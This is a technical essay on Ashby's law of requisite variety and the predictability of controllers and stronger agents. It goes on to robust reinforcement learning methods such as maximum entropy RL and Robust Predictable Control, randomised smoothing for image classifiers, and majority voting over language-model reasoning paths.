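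Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, put this *buffering* into the formula as a constant K. Writing V for variety measured in bits, they have

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Suppose a breakwater slows the current, so that drifts of one and two berths both become one, drifts of three and four both become two, and so on. K is then one bit, and the helmsman can reach the same berth every day with four different corrections instead of eight. If a lock stopped the current altogether, K would be three bits, and he could reach that berth by steering straight across every day.

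Heylighen and Joslyn therefore reject a popular, stronger version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They point to a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. This is usually enough to get it out of danger, even in a complicated environment. The bacterium is a good counterexample, but because its movements are random, an onlooker could not predict its path.

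R can need fewer responses when more than one outcome is acceptable. The thermostat in Ashby's example keeps a water bath between 36°C and 37°C, and any temperature in that range will do. If m outcomes are acceptable and no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, R needs at least r/m responses. A ferry that can unload at any of four neighbouring berths needs two corrections rather than eight.

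So premise 3 holds only for disturbances that get past the buffering and would push the result outside its tolerance. How many remain depends on the machine. Good tyres absorb some of the difference between a dry road and a wet one, but no part of a delivery car can absorb a traffic jam, so the car has to wait or drive around it. The argument also leaves open whether training will produce a policy that responds to many disturbances or one that keeps its behaviour simple and avoids them.

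### An observer who sees the disturbance

Ashby's inequality also supports an objection to premise 4, the assumption that the observer does not know the conditions or cannot work out the response. The lower limit on H(E) is smallest when H(R|D) is zero, which means the disturbance completely determines the response. Someone who sees the disturbance and knows the rule can then predict the response without error. For example, the ferry's steering has three bits of entropy for a passenger who ignores the river, but a passenger with a current gauge and the helmsman's list of corrections can predict it exactly.

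Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states that a controller must not only have enough actions but also select the right one for each disturbance. In the simplest case, its knowledge is a list that pairs each disturbance with an action. A thermostat's list has two entries, one of which pairs "temperature too low" with "heat". An observer with the same list and a thermometer in the same room knows whether the heater is on.

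In practice, the objection is weaker for forecasts made well in advance. Some regulators respond to a threat before it does any harm, as a mouse runs for its hole when a cat approaches. Anyone watching the cat gets about as much warning as the mouse. Other regulators, like the thermostat in the water bath, respond only once the temperature has begun to change. To predict either kind of regulator's actions next week, an observer must first predict next week's disturbances, and knowing the regulator's rule does not help with that.

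The observer may also have to watch many things at once. Ashby treats a combination of disturbances as a single, compound one, such as the traffic and gusts of wind that a cyclist has to deal with together. In one exercise, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present at any moment, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. An observer who can detect only nine of the dangers will be unsure of the insect's response whenever that response depends on the tenth.

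The steadier a regulator keeps a result, the less an observer can learn from that result about the conditions or the actions that kept it steady. Ashby describes a buyer who tests two water baths against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record doesn't show when the disturbances came. Likewise, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether it is hot outside, so she cannot tell how hard the air conditioner is working either, unless she can hear it.

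However, a thermostat cannot completely hide disturbances from someone watching the room temperature, because it relies on that temperature to detect them. Ashby shows that a regulator that gets all its information from errors in the result can never be perfect. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would have no information to act on. It therefore has to allow small errors to prevent large ones. Someone with a sensitive enough thermometer could see the room cooling and predict that the heater was about to start.

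### The stronger chess player

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, but a weak player still cannot predict a champion's next move, because she cannot work out what a strong move would be. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means for such a player to believe that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky considers his own chess too poor to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. But he would expect Kasparov to win a game between them. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a prediction about the result, which the game can prove wrong.

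Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, even if he doesn't know where in the city they start. To be confident, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the streets and plans well enough to get there.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a later page on the same idea, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own. It uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, to explain why strength and unpredictability go together. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. As a program becomes stronger, she grows less sure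 of its moves and more sure that it will win.

The argument shows that the weaker player must fail to predict some of the stronger player's moves, but not how many. Nearly anyone can guess that a champion who has lost a queen will take one back if it is safe to do so. *Vingean uncertainty* also allows for very simple, closed games in which people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect program would not surprise an attentive ten-year-old.

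How predictable a program is also depends on the observer's tools. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the makers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With a copy of the program and a similar computer, they can often get the move by running it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety. For chess programs, at least, the impossibility applies to an observer who must rely on her own weaker play.

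Yampolskiy's paper quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence differs from that of a random number generator. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, a weak chess player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she suspects that it has found something she missed, but if RandomBlue does so, she assumes it has blundered. Her forecast for any single move is the same against either opponent, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, so unpredictable actions are not evidence of a reliable result.

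One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that none of this was remarkable, because every control system produces a predictable result through unpredictable actions. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can forecast the temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat example shows that the effect does not require intelligence. But the reader also claimed that in all the examples, including chess, nobody can predict the actions because nobody can predict the circumstances. That does not fully explain chess, because a weak player cannot predict Kasparov's move even when she can see the position, whereas she could predict what the thermostat will do from the temperature alone.

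Another reader compared the champion to a pinball machine, where nobody can calculate the ball's path but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. The first half of the comparison is sound. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the limits of prediction, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks the ball bounces off.

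But the ball reaches the hole because the table slopes so that nearly every path leads there, not because the ball varies its actions. If someone covers the hole, the ball comes to rest against the cover, whereas a driver who finds the main road to the airport closed will look for another. A predictable result reached by an unpredictable path is therefore not enough to show that the five-step argument applies, since pinball has both and nothing in the machine responds to disturbances.

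### Variation within bounds

Premise 5 is weaker when an observer can rule out some actions, as the dispatcher could with the flooded underpass. A thermostat can switch the heater on or off, but it can't open a window or order more fuel. The reader who raised the thermostat example also expected the heating to run more at night than by day, and less when a room full of computers was warming the house. Those predictions may be enough for someone who pays the heating bill.

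A limited set of actions also limits what a system can withstand. Ashby describes a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds, at most once every five seconds, and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These controls can carry at most

log₂ 50 + (log₂ 9)/5 ≈ 6.3 bits per second

Ashby asks his readers to use such a figure to estimate the most disturbance from gusts, traffic and shoals that the crew can fully counter. The same figure limits how uncertain an observer can be about the orders. If an engineer makes the ship more predictable by removing some of the crew's possible actions, she also reduces the disturbance the crew can counter, unless those actions were redundant.

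How predictable actions are also depends on how they are described. In another of Ashby's examples, a searchlight follows an aircraft across the sky. Its angle to the ground changes constantly, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. It is hard to predict the beam's compass direction but easy to predict that it will point at the aircraft. Similarly, a driver on a winding lane turns the wheel all the time while keeping almost the same distance from the verge. That distance is easy to predict, and it is probably what a cyclist on the same lane cares about.

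Premise 5 also compares the responsive system with one that does not respond to conditions, but an unresponsive system can also be unpredictable. A faulty heater that switches on at random, whatever the weather, is one example. A car that never leaves its fixed route takes the same turns every day, but the dispatcher cannot predict which street it will be on at half past five, because that depends on traffic. The comparison is fair only if the unresponsive system repeats the same actions and the prediction covers only those actions.

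### How much uncertainty must remain

The objections leave a narrower conclusion, and Ashby's reasoning can be extended to say how much unpredictability it involves. Let O be whatever the observer knows in advance, and let K be the logarithm of the largest number of disturbances that a single response leaves with the same outcome. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can identify the disturbance to within K bits. It follows that

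H(R|O) ≥ H(D|O) − H(E|O) − K

The observer's uncertainty about the actions is at least her uncertainty about the conditions, minus her uncertainty about the outcome and whatever the buffering absorbs. For example, a ferry passenger who sees that the river is high knows that the drift will be between five and eight berths, which leaves her with two bits of uncertainty about the current. If the ferry always lands at the same berth and the breakwater absorbs one bit, she must have at least one bit of uncertainty about the steering. If she also reads the current gauge, that minimum falls to zero, and she can look up the steering in the helmsman's list of corrections.

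Entropy is calculated as if the observer knew everything that follows from her information, however long it would take to work out. The formula therefore sets no positive lower limit for someone who has the chess position and a copy of a deterministic program, even if she has no computer to run it on. Her inability to calculate the move is a separate source of unpredictability.

The argument thus holds when a system must respond to a disturbance and the observer either cannot see the disturbance or cannot compute the response. A delivery car's dispatcher, for example, cannot see a lorry that has just stopped across a side street. Even with every traffic camera in the city, she could not work through the car's learned model by hand to find its response. But if she can see a jam on a road with only one way around it, she can predict the car's next turn.

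## Two ways to train a robust policy: many routes or simple behaviour

A policy can withstand disturbances because it has many ways of doing its task, or because it keeps to simple behaviour that few disturbances disrupt. Two papers from 2021, with two authors in common, show that training can produce either. One rewards the system for varied actions, which makes its path harder to predict, while the other penalizes it for the information it uses, which makes its path easier to predict. Both report better robustness than ordinary reinforcement learning, though partly against different disturbances.

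### A bonus for varied actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward. If a system can observe everything relevant to its task, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, so training has no reason to preserve alternatives to a route that works. *Maximum entropy reinforcement learning* supplies a reason by adding the entropy of the policy's choices to the reward:

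J(π) = 𝔼[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

The sum is over the steps of a task. At step t the system is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives reward r. H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in that state, and the coefficient α, often called the temperature, sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary objective.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) compared the two objectives on a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained the arm on an empty table, then tested it with a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, about halfway between the puck and the goal. With the ordinary objective, the arm always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the barrier. With the entropy bonus, it used many routes, some of which still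 reached the goal. Neither policy had met a barrier in training, so the second one's success came from varying its route rather than from recognising an obstacle.

Adding random noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have quite the same effect as entropy training. In another test, a simulated agent had to cross a flat area and avoid penalized red zones near the start. The entropy-trained policy varied its actions very little beside the red zones and much more in the open space beyond them, so an observer could predict its movements best where a mistake would be penalized most. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle, which the ordinary policy always hit. When Eysenbach and Levine added noise to the ordinary policy, it could get around the obstacle too, but only by straying into the red zones.

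Varied actions also take the arm into positions that a fixed routine would never reach, so the policy practises recovering from those positions during training. This may explain the result of a test in which Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck sideways after 20 steps. Every version did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with the larger displacements.

They also tested an arm that had to insert a peg into a hole, searching for the displacement of the hole that most hurt its performance. Both methods succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 or 2 cm only the entropy-trained arm still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

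### Four routes, one closed

A small example shows what randomness can and can't do for a policy. Suppose a delivery car has four equally fast roads to choose from, one of which is closed. The car has no information about the closure and can't turn back, so it fails if it takes the closed road.

If one of four roads is closed, and each is equally likely to be the closed one, a car that always takes the same road fails 25% of the time on average, but every time if that road is closed. A car that picks a road at random fails 25% of the time whichever road is closed. Picking at random therefore lowers the worst-case failure rate from 100% to 25% without changing the average. This agrees with Ashby's law of requisite variety, since the car's choice does not depend on which road is closed.

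The protection depends on when the closure happens. An opponent who knows the policy but has to close a road before the car picks one can make the car fail at most 25% of the time. If the opponent can wait and close whichever road the car has picked, the car fails every time.

This protection leaves the dispatcher with two bits of uncertainty about the route, but it may make the total number of failed deliveries more predictable. If the closure lasts for 100 deliveries, the fixed car will fail on all of them or none, and she doesn't know which, while the random car will usually fail on 16 to 34.

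When one road is better than the others, the result also depends on α. For a single choice among options with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy chooses option i with probability

πᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α)

Entropy here uses natural logarithms, as in the mathematics of both 2021 papers. Suppose the fastest road earns a reward of 1 and each of the other three earns 0.9.

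| α | Chance of taking the fastest road | Failures if that road closes | Average reward with all roads open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 0.93 |

At the lowest setting, the policy is almost deterministic and has almost no protection. Eysenbach and Levine likewise stress that their method gives robustness only when the entropy coefficient is relatively large. At that level, the policy gives up some reward on ordinary days, when all the roads are open.

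### The theorem and its limits

Before 2021 several researchers had suggested that entropy-trained policies should be robust. Eysenbach and Levine proved a version of this claim. Let p be the *dynamics* of the training environment, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. An imaginary adversary replaces p with other dynamics p̃ from a set P̃, trying to make the policy do as badly as possible. For a task of T steps, the theorem says that

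min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T ), taken over all p̃ in P̃

The left-hand side is the worst result the adversary can cause. Training can raise the right-hand side because it depends only on the known environment p. A corollary gives the same lower bound for the plain reward, without the entropy bonus.

The two sides use different reward functions. To be robust in terms of r, the policy has to train on a *pessimistic* reward:

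r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action)

The logarithm makes losses count for more than gains. If the reward falls from 1 to 0.5, its logarithm drops by 0.69, but a rise from 1 to 1.5 adds only 0.41. The second term favours states in which the environment is random, because they are harder for an adversary to exploit. An engineer needs to know the dynamics to calculate this term, but can ignore it if the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem also requires r to be positive. If she adds the entropy bonus but keeps the original reward, the guarantee applies to a different reward from the one she cares about.

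The size of P̃ depends on a budget ε, which limits how far the adversary can change the dynamics on average along the policy's path. He can spend it on large changes in a few places or small ones in many. For tasks with a finite list of actions, a lemma gives a minimum for this budget:

ε ≥ T × (average entropy of the policy's choice at each step)

A car that chooses evenly between two streets at each of ten junctions has one bit of entropy per step, so the budget is at least ten bits. The set of disturbances that the theorem covers therefore grows as the policy's actions become less predictable. Few results in this area connect robustness and unpredictability so directly. But the lemma concerns only the size of the set, and the theorem's lower bound on performance may be very low. For example, a policy that acts completely at random has the most entropy but may never finish the task.

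The set also leaves out some disturbances that people would expect it to include. Under this formula, the adversary's penalty rises steeply when he makes rare an event that was common in training. If he makes the event impossible, as a solid wall does, the penalty is infinite and no finite budget covers it. The puck experiment therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem does not cover it. A steady push can also fall outside the theorem. In a worked example with one-dimensional motion, Eysenbach and Levine let the adversary shift the motion only if he also makes it noisier, because the penalty would be infinite if the noise stayed the same.

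### Later experiments on the entropy bonus

The 2021 experiments used small simulated tasks, and research from 2025 has revised some of their lessons. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) repeated the puck test with a wall across the best route. They argue that a bonus for varied actions usually spreads a policy's randomness along one dominant route, which helps against small disturbances but can fail badly when something blocks that route. Their alternative rewards *state entropy*, meaning variety in the places the system visits, so the policy spreads its trips over several routes.

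In the puck test, the state-entropy policy got past the wall substantially more often. The same was true in a grid maze with a large new wall. When Ashlag and colleagues instead scattered small obstacles over the maze, both kinds of entropy helped, but the bonus for varied actions helped slightly more. They ran each policy for 200 episodes and repeated the training with 25 random seeds, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

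For each method, they used the strongest bonus that reduced performance in the undisturbed task by less than 5%. The same rule would limit α to just under 0.1 for the delivery car in the four-road example, and the car would still fail half the time when its fastest road closed. An engineer who wants more protection using only the action bonus has to accept a larger loss of performance on ordinary days.

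State entropy is harder to use in practice because the training program has to estimate it from complete runs of the task. With only four runs per estimate, its advantage over the action bonus was no longer clear. With a single run, the state-entropy bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. Ashlag and colleagues describe a small grid in which the policy scores best by always following the longest path to the goal, since that path visits the most squares. This policy is deterministic and slow, and a single obstacle can stop it.

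They also prove that no entropy bonus can fully solve the problem of changed dynamics. Suppose every state and action earns the same reward. Changing the dynamics then cannot affect the total reward, so the worst case equals the ordinary case and the correct adjustment for robustness is zero. An entropy bonus ignores the rewards and generally isn't zero, so it cannot equal the worst-case loss in every task. Separately, they construct tasks in which the bonus lowers the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount.

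Two other papers suggest that more entropy isn't always better. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained controllers for two chaotic systems and then added noise to the controllers' observations. Robustness improved as α rose to an intermediate value. Above that value, it kept improving for the Lorenz equations but got worse for the other system. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) found that the entropy bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise, low-entropy actions.

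A system trained with randomness need not act randomly in use. Engineers often deploy the *mode* of a policy, which means taking its most likely action every time. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies how the training affects this deterministic version. In one example, an agent walks across a grid beside a fenced cliff. On most squares it can move in four directions, which allows up to two bits of entropy, but next to the fence it can move in only three, which allows about 1.58. The entropy bonus is therefore smaller beside the cliff, and training shifts the most likely path away from it. At higher temperatures, the path keeps further from the edge and takes longer.

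Massiani and colleagues then trained controllers for a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, with a large penalty for falling over. They trained the controllers without external noise, then tested them over 100 episodes with random noise added to their actions. Controllers trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise, even though they always took their most likely action. The reward encouraged the pendulum to lean at 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. When trained at higher temperatures, it stayed closer to upright. The hopping robot moved more slowly, and in some cases training produced a robot that stood still.

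An engineer can therefore get robustness to this kind of noise by using randomness in training, and still deploy a policy whose actions are determined by what it observes. But deploying the mode removes the protection against a closed road. If one of the four roads is even slightly faster than the others, the policy takes it every time, and the worst-case failure rate returns to 100%.

### A price on information

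The other 2021 paper, *Robust Predictable Control* by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, starts from the point that most of what a system's sensors pick up is irrelevant to its task. A camera for keeping a car in its lane may deliver millions of bits, but only a few are needed to locate the car between the lines. The paper argues that a policy that uses fewer bits can be misled in fewer ways. Its method, also called Robust Predictable Control, penalizes the policy for the information it takes from its observations.

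The method trains three parts together. An *encoder* φ turns the current observation s into a short internal description z. A model m predicts the next description from the present one and the action. The policy chooses its action from z alone. The cost at each step, in bits, is

log₂ φ(z′ | s′) − log₂ m(z′ | z, a)

where s′ is the new observation and z′ the new description. The formula charges for everything the encoder takes from the observation and gives a refund for whatever the model had already predicted. The training program multiplies the result by a price per bit, λ, subtracts it from the reward, and adjusts λ until the policy stays within a set budget.

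Suppose the description records only whether the car ahead is braking. In light traffic, that car brakes on 1% of steps and the model assigns braking that probability, so each observation takes 0.08 bits on average. If the policy's car follows so closely in stop-and-go traffic that the car ahead is equally likely to brake or not, each observation takes one bit.

A policy can therefore use fewer bits in two ways, by learning to predict better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues observed the second in a simulated driving task that rewarded speed. Policies allowed fewer bits overtook fewer cars, since overtaking requires detailed information about where the other cars are. When overtaking was impossible, the policy stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front. It used more bits when the gap shrank below 15 metres. Similarly, a simulated walking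 robot took longer strides because it needed many bits whenever a foot touched the ground.

This caution should also make the car's path easier for people to predict, since a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance has to make fewer sudden decisions. But the method measures predictability with the policy's own model, and the experiments did not test whether people could predict the car's path.

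The method also outperformed three others when each was limited to 0.3 bits per observation. The walking robot scored 3,562 with this method and 1,978 with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. It scored about 530 with the two methods that compress each observation separately.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested how the policies coped with disturbances that were absent from training:

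| Disturbance | Simulated robot | Bits per observation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss of some or all observations | HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 0.1 | Level with other methods when nothing was missing, better when much was |
| Random loss of some or all observations | Walker | 3.0 | The same |
| Worst-case nudge to the robot's position or motion | Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.3 | Withstood larger nudges than a policy without a budget |
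| Worst-case change to every observation | Ant | Several budgets | Policies with fewer bits scored higher |
| Heavier body parts, or less friction | Ant | 0.3 and 3.0 | Coped better than a policy without a budget |

When observations went missing, the policy could continue from its own predictions. The attacks on the Ant flipped robots onto their backs if they used three bits or more, while those that used fewer stayed upright. The experiments changed mass and friction much more than earlier research had, because ordinary reinforcement learning already coped with smaller changes.

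A theorem connects the information budget to predictability. Let C be the total number of units of information (in natural logarithms) that the policy may use, with later steps counting for less. If the policy stops looking after the start and acts on its own predictions, its expected score falls by at most

R × √(C/2)

where R is the highest possible score. A policy that uses almost no information would therefore do nearly as well with its eyes shut, and anyone with a copy of the model could forecast its behaviour from the starting point, apart from any random choices. But the limit is useful only when C is below two. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, that allows about 0.02 units per step. The budgets in the table were all well above this, so the experiments support the method at settings where the theorem promises nothing.

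The method's main drawback is that it scores lower on the original task when the budget is tight. Eysenbach and colleagues think this limitation is probably unavoidable.

### Closed roads and false reports

The two methods are mathematically similar, although they affect behaviour differently. An appendix to *Robust Predictable Control* shows that maximum entropy reinforcement learning is a special case of penalising information. Suppose the internal description is the action itself, and the model m always predicts that every action is equally likely. With A possible actions, the average penalty is then log A − H(π). Reducing this penalty means increasing the entropy of the actions, so the penalty's weight λ has the same role as α.

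The two methods measure their penalties against different defaults. The entropy bonus uses random choice as its default and penalizes a fixed habit most. In the four-road example, always taking the same road incurs a penalty of two bits, and choosing at random incurs none. *Robust Predictable Control* learns its default and penalizes the policy only when its observations change what it does. A fixed habit therefore incurs no penalty once the model has learned to predict it, and random choice can also avoid a penalty if it doesn't depend on what the car sees.

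Penalizing the use of information therefore does not particularly encourage the car to spread its trips over four roads. A car that always takes the same road without looking uses no information, but it fails every time if that road closes. The tests with heavier bodies and missing observations provide little evidence about such a case, since the robots could still succeed by moving as usual.

The car could instead read a traffic report and take its usual road if it's open, or a fixed backup if it isn't. If exactly one of the four roads is closed, this car never fails.

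| Policy | Average failures | Worst-case failures | Entropy of the route | Average failures if someone forges the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same road | 25% | 100% | 0 bits | 25% |
| A random road | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | 25% |
| The usual road, or the backup if it is closed | 0% | 0% | 0.81 bits | 50% |

The car that reads the report does better than the random car on both failure rates, and its route is easier to predict. It uses 0.81 bits per trip and so avoids failure on a quarter of trips. If a delivery is worth one unit of reward, reading the report is worthwhile as long as the penalty per bit is less than about 0.31.

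But a forger can now send the car onto the usual road when that road is closed, and onto the backup when the backup is closed. The car then fails in two of the four cases, twice as often as a car that never reads the report. Alternative routes or accurate information help when a road is closed, but relying on less information helps when the report is forged. An engineer has to decide which problem is more likely before choosing between the methods.

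In the four-road example, protection against an unseen closure required variety, and the experiments of Ashlag and colleagues point the same way. But when the threat is bad data, a system can become both more robust and more predictable by depending on fewer details. Neither paper supports a general rule that robustness makes a system's path less predictable.

### Finding out the conditions along the way

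A third design gives the policy a memory so that it can infer the conditions while it acts. Engineers combine this with *domain randomisation*, in which they train the policy in a simulator and vary features such as friction, weight and lighting from one run to the next. A policy that does well in all these versions is more likely to work in the real world, which the engineers hope will resemble one of them or fall between them.

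Without memory, the policy has to treat different conditions alike whenever they look alike. Suppose a warehouse robot pushes crates that are all the same size, but half are light and half are heavy. A memoryless policy may need one compromise force for both. A policy with memory can start with a gentle push and see what happens. If light crates slide nine times in ten and heavy ones only once in ten, a crate that slides has a 90% chance of being light:

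(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The robot can then choose its next push accordingly. The engineers do not need to program this calculation. The policy's memory is usually a set of numbers that a network updates at every step, and training favours updates that help the policy choose better actions later.

As Eysenbach and Levine point out, domain randomisation maximises the average reward over many environments, whereas robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense maximises the worst case. The two can differ considerably. If 1% of the training runs take place in a storm, a policy that always fails in storms loses only one percentage point of its average success rate, but its worst-case success rate is zero. Engineers can make storms more common in training, but only if they anticipate them.

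Memory changes what an observer needs to predict the system. Someone who sees only the crate cannot tell how hard the robot will push next, because that depends on how the crate responded to the previous push. An engineer with the robot's records can predict the next push more accurately, as with the adaptive vehicle described earlier.

If the delivery car has a memory and can turn back, it doesn't need a traffic report. It drives to the barrier, turns back, takes the backup road and remembers the closure the next day. The detour will surprise the dispatcher on the first day, but from then on she can expect the car to take the backup road. It is harder to predict when the car will return to its usual road, because it has to check from time to time whether that road has reopened. Unless she knows the rule for those checks, she can't tell which morning it will try.

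## Random steps that give a steady answer

In Ashby's game, steering at random could not help the helmsman, because he had only one attempt to reach the berth. Randomness can help a system that takes many random steps before it answers, because the combined answer can be steady even though nobody can predict the individual steps. The share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, for example, is nearly always close to one half. Some image classifiers and language models deliberately use randomness this way.

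### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* protects an image classifier against small changes to a picture. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change this procedure can withstand.

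Let f be the original classifier and η the noise, which adds to each brightness value a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest

Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g keeps the same label for every change to x smaller than

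R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 255 steps, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 steps in one pixel, or about 5 steps in each of a thousand pixels.

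The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the whole cloud shifts by the same amount and still mostly overlaps the original. With two labels, if the top label starts with a 90% share, or Φ(1.28), its share after a shift of size d is at least Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75%. At 0.64 the share may fall to one half, and beyond that the label can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

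The guarantee is a form of local robustness, and it requires no knowledge of how f works. Smoothing works with a classifier of any size, while Reluplex, described earlier, handles only networks of moderate size. In 2019, smoothing was the only method with a proven guarantee that researchers had scaled to full-size pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and for 49% the label was both correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled only 44% correctly, but 12% had a guarantee up to a radius of 3.

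The function g is deterministic, but no one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of a picture to certify its radius, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The program gave no answer when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied, and the program may then give no answer even where g itself is robust.

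### Voting among reasoning paths

Language models often do better on a problem when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, which adds a vote. The model solves the same problem several times at a temperature above zero, so its steps differ between attempts. A program then discards the steps and returns the most common final answer.

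Wang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Google's model PaLM-540B. Accuracy was 56.5% for a single path without random choices and 74.4% for a vote among 40 random paths. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose a model produces five independent paths, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three paths are:

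10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

If each path has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong paths reach the same answer, a majority vote is right 32% of the time with five paths and about 5% of the time with 65.

Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning paths to agree on one answer more often than wrong paths do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when wrong paths disagree, a vote can pick the right answer even if only 30% of paths reach it. For example, if seven wrong answers each get 10% of the paths, the right answer wins once there are enough votes.

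When a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the final answer easier to predict but less likely to be right. This is common on harder problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote among 64 paths with a single path, and reports that voting makes small language models less accurate on most hard science problems. The paper also tests two ways to identify, from a few early samples, the problems where voting is worthwhile. Neither the agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about each token worked.

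### Shared mistakes

The calculation for five paths assumed that they fail independently. Paths from one model have the same training behind them, so they may all misread a question in the same way. The correlation ρ measures this. It is zero if one path's success reveals nothing about another's, and one if all the paths succeed or fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct paths among N, each right with probability p:

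p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of 40 paths with pairwise correlation ρ = 0.2 has the same variance as the average of 40/8.8, or about 4.5, independent paths. Adding more paths can never raise this equivalent number above five.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the mistakes are shared. In one simple model, all the paths copy a single path with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If each is right 70% of the time, the vote does as follows:

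| Correlation ρ | Majority of five | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 85% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

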